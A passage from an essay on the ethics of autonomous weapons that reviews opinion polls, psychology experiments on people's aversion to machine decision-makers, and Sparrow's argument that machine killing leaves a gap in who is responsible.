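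A belief with a suspect origin can still be true. Someone who learned to fear sharks from a film may still be right not to swim with one. Berker makes a similar point about evolution, which presumably also produced our preference for saving more lives and our ability to do mathematics. If an evolved origin were enough to discredit an intuition, it would discredit the ones Singer wants to keep. Berker also rejects the idea that we can dismiss emotional intuitions as quick and unreliable shortcuts. Psychologists can show that a shortcut fails in probability problems because they know the right answers, but in ethics people disagree about what the right answers are.

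A successful debunking argument would therefore remove one piece of evidence that machine killing is wrong, without settling the question. Its supporters would also need to defend the principle behind their comparison of deaths, that a wrongful death is equally bad whoever or whatever causes it. Many people find that principle obvious, but they are relying on a moral intuition when they do.

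## How stable is public opposition to autonomous weapons?

Sparrow's argument depends on a widely shared convention, and anyone who wants to build public preferences into weapons or the laws about them needs those preferences to last. Polls show that most people oppose autonomous weapons, but not how many would change their minds if the weapons proved accurate.

### What the polls found

In May 2013 the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans for Charli Carpenter. They read that drones have a human pilot, but that several nations were developing robotic weapons that could choose targets and fire "without a human in the loop". They then said how they felt about the trend towards using such weapons in war. Carpenter (2013), in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons*, reports the answers:

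| Answer | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Strongly oppose | 39% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% |
| Not sure | 18% |
| Somewhat favour | 16% |
| Strongly favour | 10% |

In response to a second question, 53% supported a campaign for a treaty requiring human involvement in every decision to take a life, 19% opposed it and 28% weren't sure.

Carpenter also asked people in this survey to explain their answers in their own words, so Dean's complaint that it didn't ask for their reasons isn't quite right. According to Carpenter's article in Good Authority, supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops, and hardly any thought the weapons might reduce war crimes. Most opponents gave moral reasons, and three of the four most common themes in their comments were humanity, moral conscience and civilians. A smaller group just called the idea creepy or sick.

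Many people who chose "not sure" also had doubts. One wrote, "It sounds like something I would oppose," in a comment Carpenter quotes on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Carpenter reasonably takes such comments as support for caution, but this person had just admitted not knowing enough to have a fully formed opinion. Military personnel, who presumably know more about weapons than most people, were more opposed than the general public, and those on active duty were the most opposed.

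Between 2017 and 2021 the market research company Ipsos ran three international polls on these weapons:

| Fieldwork | Countries | Opposed | In favour | Unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2017 | 23 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| November–December 2018 | 26 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| November 2020–January 2021 | 28 | 61% | 21% | 17% |

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch coordinated, commissioned the 2018 poll and the last one, which Ipsos carried out. Respondents read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that, unlike current drones, could select and attack targets without human intervention. They then said how they felt about using these weapons in war. The question is reasonably neutral, though it mentions morality before people answer.

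Opposition looks very steady between the last two polls, but each poll used a new sample, so many individuals could have changed their minds in opposite directions without affecting the total. Earlier, between 2017 and 2018, opposition rose by 24 percentage points in China and 21 in Turkey, and fell by 10 in Russia, according to Human Rights Watch. In the United States, support fell from 34% in the 2017 poll (Ipsos, *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*) to 24% in the 2018 poll (Ipsos, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose…*, 2019). Wording may explain part of these changes, since Human Rights Watch says the question changed slightly after 2017, although Ipsos says it was the same in all three polls. But if a slight change of wording can move opposition in a country by 20 points, many people there can't have had a firm view.

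In the last two polls, opponents also chose their concerns from a list. In Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), where they could choose several, 66% of opponents agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. Fewer were worried that the weapons would be "unaccountable" (53%), fail technically (42%) or be illegal (24%).

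Two thirds of opponents is about 40% of everyone in the poll (0.66 × 0.61), which matches Dean's estimate of how many people feel unease or revulsion. The poll does not establish that this 40% hold a firm moral conviction. Ticking a box that says machines should not be allowed to kill takes little effort, and nobody asked them whether they would still say so if the machine killed fewer civilians.

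### Does an experiment measure the public's conscience?

In the American experiment mentioned earlier, published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz tested what would change people's minds. Support ranged from 41% to 61% depending on how effective the weapons were and whether they protected US soldiers. In a comparison group that read no such details, 48% were opposed, 38% were in favour and 15% were unsure. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context, and that it was too early to conclude from public opposition that the weapons violate the Martens clause.

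Carpenter disagreed in a post on Duck of Minerva, arguing in part that the experiment was one-sided. Horowitz described weapons that worked well and saved American soldiers, but never weapons that malfunctioned or massacred civilians, though both possibilities had worried people in 2013. Carpenter wrote that Horowitz would have been the first to object if a researcher had told respondents only about robots running wild.

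Carpenter's deeper objection is that people's consciences are supposed to restrain them when they have something to gain, so it's no surprise that fewer people object when a researcher offers them a benefit. More people will approve of torture if they read that a bomb is about to go off and that torture will reveal where it is. This shows what it takes to make some of them set aside their moral objection to torture, not that they never had one. Carpenter therefore thinks the best evidence in Horowitz's study comes from the comparison group, where opponents outnumbered supporters, as they had in 2013.

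In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had tested whether context changes people's attitudes, and Carpenter agreed that it did. He left out weapons that were worse than the alternatives because Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed, and the informative test was whether they would still object after hearing good news about the weapons.

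He also doubted that a poll without context gives a truer picture. Most people have never thought about autonomous weapons, so they may make up an answer on the spot, and they will hear arguments from politicians, generals and campaigners before a government decides anything. Answers to a plain question also don't show whether people dislike autonomy or weapons in general, since a pacifist would oppose any weapon. Asking people to explain themselves has limits too, because moral attitudes are often unconscious and hard to put into words, as Haidt's volunteers found.

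Carpenter is right about soldiers. If people accept a weapon because it protects their own side, we learn little about whether they think it is wrong. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, a survey of 2,500 Americans, support for developing lethal autonomous weapons rose when people learned that rivals or allies were already doing so. But the paper also reports that competition from other countries had no effect on support for international cooperation to limit military AI. People can want their country to keep up with others and still want all countries to accept limits.

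Carpenter's argument is weaker when the benefit goes to someone else. Carpenter accepts that supporting the weapons because they would protect civilians is a moral position, and a person who changes their mind for that reason may well be following their conscience. Horowitz similarly says that a moral judgement can include weighing costs and benefits. So we can learn something about the public's conscience from an experiment that varies the danger to civilians but keeps the danger to soldiers the same.

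### What happens when the machine makes fewer mistakes

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024) report an experiment of this kind with 999 Americans. Participants read about a United Nations force fighting the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force has found a suspected training camp in a village. Its commander can attack the camp with a remote-controlled drone, where a human pilot chooses the targets, or an autonomous drone, where a computer program chooses them. Both drones keep the UN troops out of danger, but either might mistake civilians for insurgents.

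Each participant read one of five versions and said which drone the commander should use. In the basic version, 7% chose the autonomous drone. The table's percentages for the other versions are approximate, calculated from the published odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of a choice in one group divided by the odds in another, where the odds are the share who make the choice divided by the share who don't.

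| What participants read about the risk to civilians | Chose the autonomous drone |
| --- | --- |
| No figures | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Equal, and officers will answer for unlawful deaths | about 16% |
| Somewhat higher for the remote-controlled drone | about 60% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | about 65% |

When the risks were equal, nearly everyone wanted a human pilot, but when the autonomous drone was even modestly safer for civilians, most people chose it. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from Peace Research Center Prague, describes a survey in four countries where information about risk had similar effects in all of them.

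Some of the original opposition came from assumptions about accuracy. In a separate survey, 300 people read the basic version and estimated the risk of hitting the wrong target, on average, at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. When participants in the main experiment explained why they preferred the human pilot, they often wrote that a person would be better at recognising civilians.

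Responsibility had much less effect, and the rise from about 13% to 16% could easily be due to chance. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 57% said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by the autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than the others to choose it. Only 8 of 216 participants in the basic version of the main experiment mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice, although about half of the opponents in the Ipsos polls had ticked "unaccountable". People seem to pick this concern from a list more often than they think of it themselves.

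Rosendorf and colleagues couldn't vary dignity in the same way, because if being killed by a machine is undignified, it is undignified in every version. Instead, they asked participants three questions a month later, and 836 answered. Participants rated how far they agreed that even terrorists should be treated with dignity and that only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and they judged whether executing prisoners with an autonomous machine would be a more serious violation of the prisoners' dignity. People with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But the link was not statistically significant among people who had read that the autonomous drone was safer, and it disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample to look more like the American population.

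Even the link that remained may have little to do with dignity, because agreeing that only humans should kill humans is more or less the same as opposing autonomous weapons. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference between the drones in terms of human dignity, but 41% thought that being killed by the computer program was less ethical. One participant in the main experiment wrote that if a drone is killing people, "it needs to be done by human hands", a principle that is not obviously about the victim's dignity.

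The experiment probably makes opinion look more changeable than it is. Participants could answer "neither", but those who did then had to pick a drone. A person who thinks both attacks are wrong may choose the one that kills fewer civilians and still want a ban on autonomous weapons. The researchers also presented the risk figures as facts about previous operations. In a real debate, the army would supply the figures and its critics would dispute them.

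Making the autonomous drone much safer had no clear effect beyond that of making it somewhat safer. More than a third of participants still chose the human pilot. Some may have disbelieved or forgotten the figures, but others would probably have objected however accurate the drone was.

### Four kinds of reaction

So far the choice has been between a firm moral conviction and a changeable opinion. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that two separate things determine how stable someone's attitude is. One is whether the person holds it as a moral conviction. The other is whether the person cares about what the weapons are or about what they do. Together these give four types, which Horowitz and Maxey named in a 2020 draft. The names fit the two questions roughly as follows, and the examples are invented:

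| Type | Moral conviction? | Concerned with | Example | What might change the person's mind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral instinct | Yes | What the weapon is | "A machine must never decide to kill." | Very little |
| Moral outcome | Yes | What it does | "It will kill innocent people." | Evidence that it protects civilians |
| Technology sceptic | No | What it is | "I don't trust computers." | Getting used to the technology |
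| Operational outcome | No | What it does | "It won't win battles." | Evidence that it works |

Horowitz and Maxey tested the scheme with survey experiments in two rounds of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large American survey. They found that moral conviction is common and that people oppose autonomous weapons for a mix of reasons. Some people's attitudes depended on outcomes, and the protection of civilians mattered most.

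The second row of the table explains how opponents can give moral reasons in one survey and choose the autonomous drone in another. Many of the people who gave Carpenter moral reasons were worried about foreign civilians. If they had read that a human pilot would hit more civilians, the same concern would have given them a reason to prefer the machine, so their answers could change while their values stayed the same. This also means that the people who chose the "moral line" box in the Ipsos polls were probably of two kinds, those who would oppose even a perfect weapon and those who can't imagine that a machine would be careful enough.

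### Comparison with a settled taboo

If a weapon is taboo, we would expect people to reject it even when using it would do less harm. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) tested this for several weapons, though not autonomous ones. Like the Moral Machine, it used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of each option.

In January 2023, 1,046 Americans read about a conflict between Japan and both China and Russia, in which the United States was considering an attack on a weapons factory. Each person saw 10 pairs of possible attacks, rated each attack from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval), and chose one from each pair. The attacks differed in the weapon, the country, the chance of success (65% or 95%) and the number of people they would kill ("some", "many" or "a massive amount").

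Allison and colleagues published a statistical model of the ratings. For an attack on a Russian factory with a 65% chance of success, it gives these averages:

| Weapon | Kills "some" people | Kills "a massive amount" of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | 2.90 | 2.18 |
| Cluster munitions | 2.67 | 1.97 |
| Chemical | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| Nuclear | 1.78 | 1.48 |

People disliked a nuclear attack that killed "some" people more than a conventional attack that killed "a massive amount". In these ratings, changing the weapon from conventional to nuclear made a bigger difference than raising the death toll from the lowest level to the highest, although Allison and colleagues describe casualties as the strongest influence overall and participants said casualties mattered most to them. People also accepted a lower chance of military success to avoid using nuclear weapons. When a nuclear attack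 had a 95% chance of working and a non-nuclear one had 65%, they chose the non-nuclear attack 76% of the time.

Opposition to autonomous drones was also very strong when the risks were the same, with about 87% of Rosendorf's participants choosing the human pilot. But most of that opposition disappeared when choosing the human pilot would have put more civilians in danger. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because one measured approval of attacks with vague death tolls and the other used a forced choice between drones with stated risks. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that most Americans don't yet regard autonomous weapons as they regard nuclear ones. Cluster munitions may be a closer comparison. Fewer than a third of participants strongly supported banning them, and in 2013 a third of Carpenter's respondents strongly supported the campaign against autonomous weapons.

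Even the aversion to nuclear weapons has limits. Allison and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which most Americans would have backed a nuclear attack that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. If a taboo can be real and still give way in a survey like that, Carpenter is right that changing people's opinions in an experiment doesn't prove they had no moral objection. Decades of campaigning, treaties and photographs of Hiroshima also reinforced the nuclear taboo, whereas the public has had much less time to form a view of autonomous weapons.

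### How much of the opposition is principled?

Most of the opposition is probably principled, if "principled" means "based on moral reasons". Most opponents who explained their view to Carpenter gave moral reasons, and two thirds of opponents in the Ipsos polls chose the moral answer.

Far fewer people seem to oppose the weapons regardless of how well they perform. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, 52% of Americans were opposed and 70% of those ticked the moral answer, or about 36% of all American respondents. In Rosendorf's experiment, 35–40% rejected the autonomous drone when it was safer for civilians. The two figures are close but may describe different people. The first includes people who would change their minds if the weapons proved accurate. The second includes people who didn't believe the risk figures, and leaves out those who picked the safer drone only because they had to choose one. A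 reasonable guess is that about a third of Americans have an objection that better performance wouldn't remove. That is a large minority, but still a minority, which makes it harder to find the widespread convention in Sparrow's argument.

Rosendorf and colleagues predict that if autonomous weapons become better than humans at telling civilians from fighters, the public will support them and a ban may be hard to sustain. They suggest that campaigners combine warnings about accidents with arguments that killing by machine is wrong in itself, because better technology could make the warnings obsolete. But their participants changed their minds after reading that the autonomous drone was safer. Nobody has shown that a real autonomous weapon is safer, so people who oppose these weapons because of the danger to civilians have no reason yet to stop.

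## Do people object to the machine or to how well it decides?

Surveys about autonomous weapons can't fully separate people who think a machine should never decide who dies from people who just doubt that it would decide well. Psychologists have come closer with experiments, mostly by holding the decision constant and changing who makes it.

People could object to a machine because it might decide badly, because it doesn't explain its decisions, or because it is a machine. Evidence that it makes fewer mistakes than a person should answer the first objection, and reasoning that people can follow should answer the second. Someone with the third objection would reject even an accurate machine with transparent reasoning.

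### Aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. They found that people lose confidence in a statistical model faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake, as Myers and Everett (2025) recount in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*. These people are reacting to how well the model performs, but they hold it to a higher standard than the human.

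Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite of algorithm aversion, which they called "algorithm appreciation". When people estimated quantities or predicted which songs would become popular, they followed advice more closely if they thought it came from an algorithm. Those questions have right answers, and nobody gets hurt if the advice is wrong. Several literature reviews cited in *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) find that aversion is especially strong for decisions with a moral side. People often disagree about the right answer to a moral dilemma, so there is no agreed way to show that a machine decides well.

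Algorithm aversion covers only cases in which the machine is at least as good as the human. The driving experiment described earlier didn't mention how well the computer program drove, so some of the gap between the program and the human driver could come from reasonable doubt about a new car.

### When the machine gets it right

Bigman and Gray ran nine studies, and in several they told participants how the decision turned out. In one, a US drone over Baghdad finds a man in a crowded suburb who looks like a known terrorist. Either a computer system or a colonel decides to fire. Some participants read that the missile missed the terrorist and killed four children on their way to school. Others read that it killed the terrorist and slightly injured a few civilians. Everyone then rated how acceptable it was for the computer or the colonel to make the decision.

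| Decision | Outcome | Human | Machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Missile strike | Good for half the participants, bad for half | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child | Child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child | Child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

In the missile study, replacing the colonel with the computer lowered the average rating by 1.63 points, while replacing the good outcome with the deaths of four children lowered it by only 0.71. The gap between colonel and computer was not significantly smaller when the strike succeeded.

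So people weren't objecting only because they imagined a disaster. But a bad decision-maker can succeed once by luck, so Bigman and Gray also gave participants a track record. When a doctor and a computer each had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants wanted the computer to decide about the child's surgery. When the computer's success rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%, 72% did. Rosendorf's participants, choosing between two drones, responded similarly once the autonomous one was safer for civilians.

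The effect disappeared when each participant read about only one decision-maker. Every participant was told that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, but the computer's rating was not significantly higher when it succeeded 95% of the time than when it matched the doctors. The computer with the 95% success rate received an average rating of 2.63, compared with 2.94 for the average doctor, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

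These results are compatible because the participants answered different questions. People who choose between the doctor and the computer can see that the doctor will fail five times as often, and a hospital deciding whether to buy the system makes the same comparison. People who rate the computer alone are asked whether it is appropriate for a computer to decide, and may never think about the patients a doctor would have lost. A relative who hears afterwards that a computer made the decision is probably in the same position.

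People were more comfortable when the computer only gave advice. Of 100 participants, 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the computer's recommendation, 32 wanted the doctor alone and 4 wanted the computer alone. Bigman and Gray treat this study as inconclusive, and it gave no success rates. Still, the 32 who wanted the doctor alone turned down advice the doctor could have ignored.

### The missing mind

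Bigman and Gray attribute much of the aversion to mind perception, the extent to which people see something as able to think (agency) and feel (experience). In the parole study, participants rated both abilities on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave a human committee 3.88 for agency and 3.70 for experience, and the computer 2.73 for agency but only 1.20 for experience.

They then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap in acceptability went along with these differences:

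total gap = part linked to agency + part linked to experience + remainder

Perceived mind accounted for about 60% of the 1.62-point gap in the parole study, leaving a remainder of about 0.64 points. In both surgery studies, the remainder was too small to distinguish from zero.

A mediation analysis can't show what causes what. People who already dislike the idea of a computer granting parole may rate it low on everything, including its mind. A more convincing test is to change how much of a mind people think the machine has and see whether their acceptance of its decisions changes too. Bigman and Gray tried this in two ways.

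In one study, half the participants heard a recording of the medical computer in which it said in a flat voice that it had no emotions, while the other half heard it say in an expressive voice that it could feel. The expressive version raised the rating for experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but acceptability hardly changed, from 2.29 to 2.43. Bigman and Gray suspect that people found a computer with feelings creepy, which cancelled out any benefit. The difference between the recordings may also have been too weak, since even the expressive computer's rating for experience was in the bottom quarter of the scale.

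The other study involved no machine. Participants read about versions of Colonel Jones who were more or less able to think and to feel. Acceptability was 0.56 points lower for a colonel with little ability to think, and 0.48 lower for one with little ability to feel. People therefore seem to want even a human decision-maker to have feelings. But the unfeeling colonel averaged 2.76, well above the computer's 1.90 in the similar missile study. The comparison is rough because different people took part, but it suggests that people object to more than a computer's lack of feeling.

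It is also unclear whether people who object to a machine's lack of a mind are objecting to how well it decides or to the machine itself. Some may think that compassion makes an officer notice the children on the road and hold fire. Their concern is competence, so a computer that reliably noticed children should reassure them. Others may think that only someone who can feel what a death means should cause one, and they object to the machine itself. Both groups would give the machine the same low rating for experience, so the ratings can't distinguish the two objections. Ratings also can't settle the separate question of whether killing really does require a mind.

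### The decision matters too

In eight experiments on end-of-life care with 5,837 people, Laakasuo and colleagues found that people disapprove of some decisions made by machines but not others. If people simply disliked mindless decision-makers, they should disapprove of them all. In the story of Andy, the man in a coma, English speakers approved of turning off life support 0.76 points more on a seven-point scale when a human doctor made the decision than when a robot did. In a Czech sample, the gap was 0.52 points. When the decision was to keep Andy alive, approval did not differ significantly between the human and the robot in either group.

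Bigman and Gray asked whether the machine should be the one to decide, while Laakasuo and colleagues mostly asked whether the decision was right. Someone can believe that a robot should not decide about Andy and also that this robot, once put in charge, made the right decision.

A worry about competence could explain why only one of the decisions produced a gap. If a doctor wrongly keeps a patient on a ventilator, someone can correct the mistake next week, but nobody can correct the mistake of wrongly turning it off. Someone who doubts the robot's prognosis therefore has good reason to object when it turns off the ventilator and little reason to object when it waits.

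Laakasuo and colleagues tested this with 1,089 people by describing the doctor, human or robot, either as precise and praised by colleagues or as constantly making mistakes. When both were highly competent, the gap between human and robot for turning off life support shrank to 0.15 points, which could be chance, as the competence explanation predicts. But a gap of 0.47 points appeared for keeping Andy alive, and doubts about competence can't easily explain why people rated a competent robot lower for the cautious choice.

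The researchers suggest that people penalise a machine for whichever decision seems worse, and that once the prognosis is reliable, keeping Andy alive may be the worse one. This explanation fits the result, but they came up with it afterwards. They say the field has no theory that predicts which decision will produce a gap, and they call all eight experiments exploratory because none of their hypotheses held up consistently.

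Another experiment tested whether a patient's consent makes a difference. In it, 830 people read about a human or robot doctor who complies when an elderly, terminally ill patient who can't breathe properly repeatedly asks to die. When the doctor removed the respirator, the gap between ratings of the human and the robot was 0.29 points and not statistically significant. The gap was significant when the doctor never started the respirator, gave pain relief that also killed the patient, or sedated the patient in order to cause death. According to the paper's abstract, the gap disappeared for active euthanasia, but that is too broad, because it remained for sedation intended to cause death, the most active method. The plausible values for the gap when the respirator was removed ran from −0.11 to 0.70, so it may be no smaller than the others. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people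 accept a machine more readily when it does what the patient asks, though it would make sense if they did.

### Blaming a pilot and blaming a drone

People can want a machine to do the same as a human and still judge it differently. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz borrowed a dilemma from the film *Eye in the Sky*. A missile can kill terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but a child may die in the blast. Military and legal commanders approve the strike. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then launches the missile or cancels the strike.

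In two of the three studies, participants overwhelmingly said beforehand that the missile should be launched, whoever was in charge. But afterwards they blamed the human pilot more than the machines for cancelling the launch, and less for going ahead with it. The difference was small (*d* of about 0.2).

Malle and colleagues think the chain of command explains the difference. A pilot who launches has the excuse of following an approved plan, while a pilot who cancels is going against that plan. People may not think of a drone as having superiors in the same sense, so the excuse doesn't occur to them. The third study supports this. When the researchers called the drone "autonomous" only once, the difference between drone and pilot was no longer significant. When they gave the pilot full authority to decide, the extra blame for cancelling fell from more than 20 points on a 100-point scale to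 8.5.

These findings leave out many of the people who matter most to this question. In the first study, the researchers excluded 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone because their comments, such as "it's a machine" or "merely programmed", showed that they didn't accept that a machine could make a moral decision. Some of these people may strongly object to killing by machine. Others may see a drone as an ordinary tool, since most of those excluded gave the machine little or no blame.

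A machine's appearance can also change how people judge it. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz used a story about a runaway train in a coal mine that will kill four miners unless a repairman or a robot switches it to another track, where it will kill one. People blamed the human more for switching and the robot more for not switching. When the story came with drawings, this pattern appeared for a mechanical-looking robot but not for a humanlike one, although the text described the two identically. A robot's appearance shouldn't affect how well it switches a train. But the effect seems fragile. Laakasuo and colleagues note that it appeared in only two of the three studies, and Malle and Scheutz say it can vanish when the story emphasises the people who may die.

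### Expecting a cold calculator

The miners' story suggests that people want robots to sacrifice one person to save four. But Myers and Everett found that people expect AI to make such sacrifices and don't trust advisers who recommend them.

In their first two studies, about 2,000 people in Britain read moral dilemmas, then advice from either a trained human expert or an AI. In one dilemma, a group is hiding from enemy soldiers and someone must smother a crying baby or everyone will be found. The expert and the AI gave identically worded advice. Participants trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it again and blamed people more for following its advice.

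Even people who agreed with the AI's advice expected to disagree with it more in future than with a human who had given the same advice. They seemed to regard good advice from an AI as a fluke. This complicates every experiment in which a human and a machine make the same decision, because participants may still have different expectations about what each will decide next. A person who rates a successful missile strike as unacceptable when a computer ordered it may be thinking about the other strikes it will order.

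The last study tested what people expect a machine to recommend. Its 377 participants read about an armed man who threatens to blow up a building with everyone in it unless an employee kills one colleague. They also read the recommendations of four anonymous advisers. One always recommended killing the colleague, and another always refused to. A third refused when the killing would save 5 people but recommended it when it would save 1,000. The fourth changed its recommendation only when the employee was a woman instead of a man. Participants were told that at least one adviser was an AI, and 48.5% picked the one that always recommended killing as the most likely to be an AI. Participants put the most trust in the adviser that always refused.

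People expect an AI to add up lives and act on the total, more than they expect it to be erratic. Many of them think this is the wrong way to decide. That is an objection to how well the machine decides, but it concerns the machine's values, so a lower error rate wouldn't answer it. A designer could build a machine that refuses to sacrifice people, but that would help only partly, because even among advisers who refused, people tended to trust AIs less than humans.

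### Does an explanation help?

Doctors often say they resist medical AI because it doesn't explain its decisions. Laakasuo and colleagues cite interviews with 30 physicians who were unwilling to accept an AI's decisions without understanding the reasons. They tested whether explanations matter to the public too, by having 1,097 people read about a highly competent AI that turned off a patient's life support. For half the participants, the AI used a method that people can follow, such as a decision tree, and the text briefly explained how it reached the decision. For the other half, it used a method such as a deep neural network, and the text explained why nobody could trace its reasoning. The AI's past accuracy varied at random between 77% and 97%.

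People noticed the difference in explainability, but explainability raised their approval by only 0.21 points on the seven-point scale. The researchers estimated that about 12 percentage points of extra accuracy would make up for having no explanation. The study had no human doctor, so it can't show how much of the gap between humans and machines comes from a lack of explanation. But 0.21 is little more than a quarter of the 0.76 gap in the first experiment, so a lack of explanation probably isn't the main reason for the gap.

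A family at a bedside might want to ask questions, mention something the records left out, and hear a doctor defend the decision. This experiment offered a summary of how a decision tree works, which is a poor substitute for that conversation, so it may underestimate how much a proper explanation would help.

### People who have to decide for themselves

In all these experiments, participants judged somebody else's decision, but Hüholt and Szech had 5,639 people make their own. They could let a $5 donation pay for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria, or switch to a $7 donation that would give vitamin A to seven children. Both donations would reduce young children's risk of dying. For many participants the choice was real, because the researchers paid out one donation in ten.

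Before choosing, half the participants could hand the decision to an AI and half could hand it to another participant. Either way, they would never learn which charity got the money.

| Participants | Handed it to an AI | Handed it to a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly students in Karlsruhe | 17% | 6.75% |
| Representative samples in Germany and the United States | 27.8% | 18.3% |

Most people made the decision themselves, but those who wanted to avoid it were more willing to give it to an AI. For some of the students, the decision was which of two donation vouchers to destroy, which is closer to choosing whom to harm. They handed it to the AI about as often as the other students did.

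Hüholt and Szech think that people were trying to escape responsibility and adjusted their beliefs to justify doing so. In the larger study, some participants faced a real decision and others a hypothetical one. People who could hand the decision to an AI did so more often when it was real (30% versus 26%), while people who could hand it to another person did so less often (16% versus 21%). Those with the AI option also rated AI as better at moral decisions when the choice was real, at 2.81 on a five-point scale instead of 2.63. Those with the human option rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. Everyone knew equally little about the AI, so the most likely reason for the higher rating is that people found it convenient to believe.

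This account is plausible, though the shift in beliefs was small. A simpler explanation could be partly right: another participant knows no more about charities than you do, so there is little reason to hand them the decision, but an AI might know more. Of the students who handed the decision to the AI, 44% said that it would decide better, compared with 4% of those who handed it to a person. If the human alternative had been an expert on malaria, students might well have preferred the expert to the AI.

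The study also didn't ask the children's families what they thought. Hüholt and Szech cite earlier work in which people rewarded others less for handing a decision to a machine than to a human, and a study of imaginary layoffs in which the employees who might lose their jobs preferred a human to decide. The person who has to make a painful choice may thus welcome a machine that the people affected would reject. This is a problem for human authorisation, because an officer or doctor who is supposed to check the machine's decision has a motive to believe it is right, and this motive grows as the decision gets harder.

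### How the findings fit together

| Study | What people had to say | Human alternative | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bigman and Gray | Should it make this decision? | Driver, parole board, doctor or officer | Human strongly preferred |
| Laakasuo and colleagues | Was the decision right? | Doctor | Human preferred for some decisions |
| Malle and colleagues | How much blame does it deserve? | Pilot | Small differences that depend on the action |
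| Myers and Everett | Do you trust its advice? | Trained adviser | Human preferred |
| Hüholt and Szech | Will you hand it your own decision? | Another participant | AI preferred |

The same person could give all of these answers. She might think that a computer shouldn't decide about a stranger's life support, approve if it decides to keep the stranger alive, trust an ethicist more than a chatbot, and still let an AI choose between two charities to avoid choosing herself. The only result that favours AI comes from the study in which the human wasn't an expert and the participant wanted to avoid making the decision.

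The surgery choice gives the best idea of how much each objection matters. If people cared only about competence, about half should have chosen the doctor when the doctor and the computer had equal success rates, but 93% did. Unless some participants didn't believe the figures, nearly everyone had some preference for a human that was unrelated to results. Yet most of them gave up that preference when the computer's success rate was 20 percentage points higher, and only 28% still chose the doctor.

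The objection to the machine itself therefore seems to be very common but usually weak. Most people prefer a human when the two perform equally well, but accept the machine when it would save many more lives and the difference is easy to see. A minority object much more strongly.

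## Does machine killing leave no one responsible?

Many opponents of autonomous weapons in the Ipsos polls called them "unaccountable". The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that this worry may explain the horror many people feel at military robots. If a robot commits an atrocity, there may be nobody it would be right to punish.

The philosophical version of the worry began with machines that learn from experience. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that makers and operators can't fairly be held responsible for what these machines do after learning, because they can't predict it. Society would then have to either give up the machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

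### Sparrow's process of elimination

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied the idea to war. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, run by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the AI has recognised the surrender. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other enemy soldiers. Nobody who built or launched the aircraft foresaw the bombing. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot with a war crime, but it is unclear whom they should charge here.

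The programmers might be responsible. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army took on the risk by using it. The aircraft also learns, so its choices may depend more on its experience than on its original program. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

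Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and has to answer for it if it does. But a shell doesn't choose its target. Sparrow argues that the more a weapon makes its own choices, the less fair it is to blame the officer for them.

That leaves the aircraft itself. In Sparrow's view, nobody can be responsible for a crime unless it is possible to punish them, and punishment has to involve suffering. The army could dismantle the aircraft, which might satisfy a wish for revenge, but the aircraft wouldn't suffer. If engineers built a machine that could suffer as people do, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and there would be no point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

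Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. An army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. In practice, the threat of prosecution also can't restrain anyone if courts can never identify a culprit. If the army simply declared the commander responsible, it would risk punishing an officer for something the officer didn't control.

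Sparrow accepts that requiring human authorisation would avoid the problem for a while. He doubts the requirement would last, because combat is becoming too fast for people, enemies can jam the link between weapon and operator, and a country whose weapons need approval for each strike will be at a disadvantage. Even an operator who approves every strike may rely on an AI to identify the targets.

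### Tolerable risk

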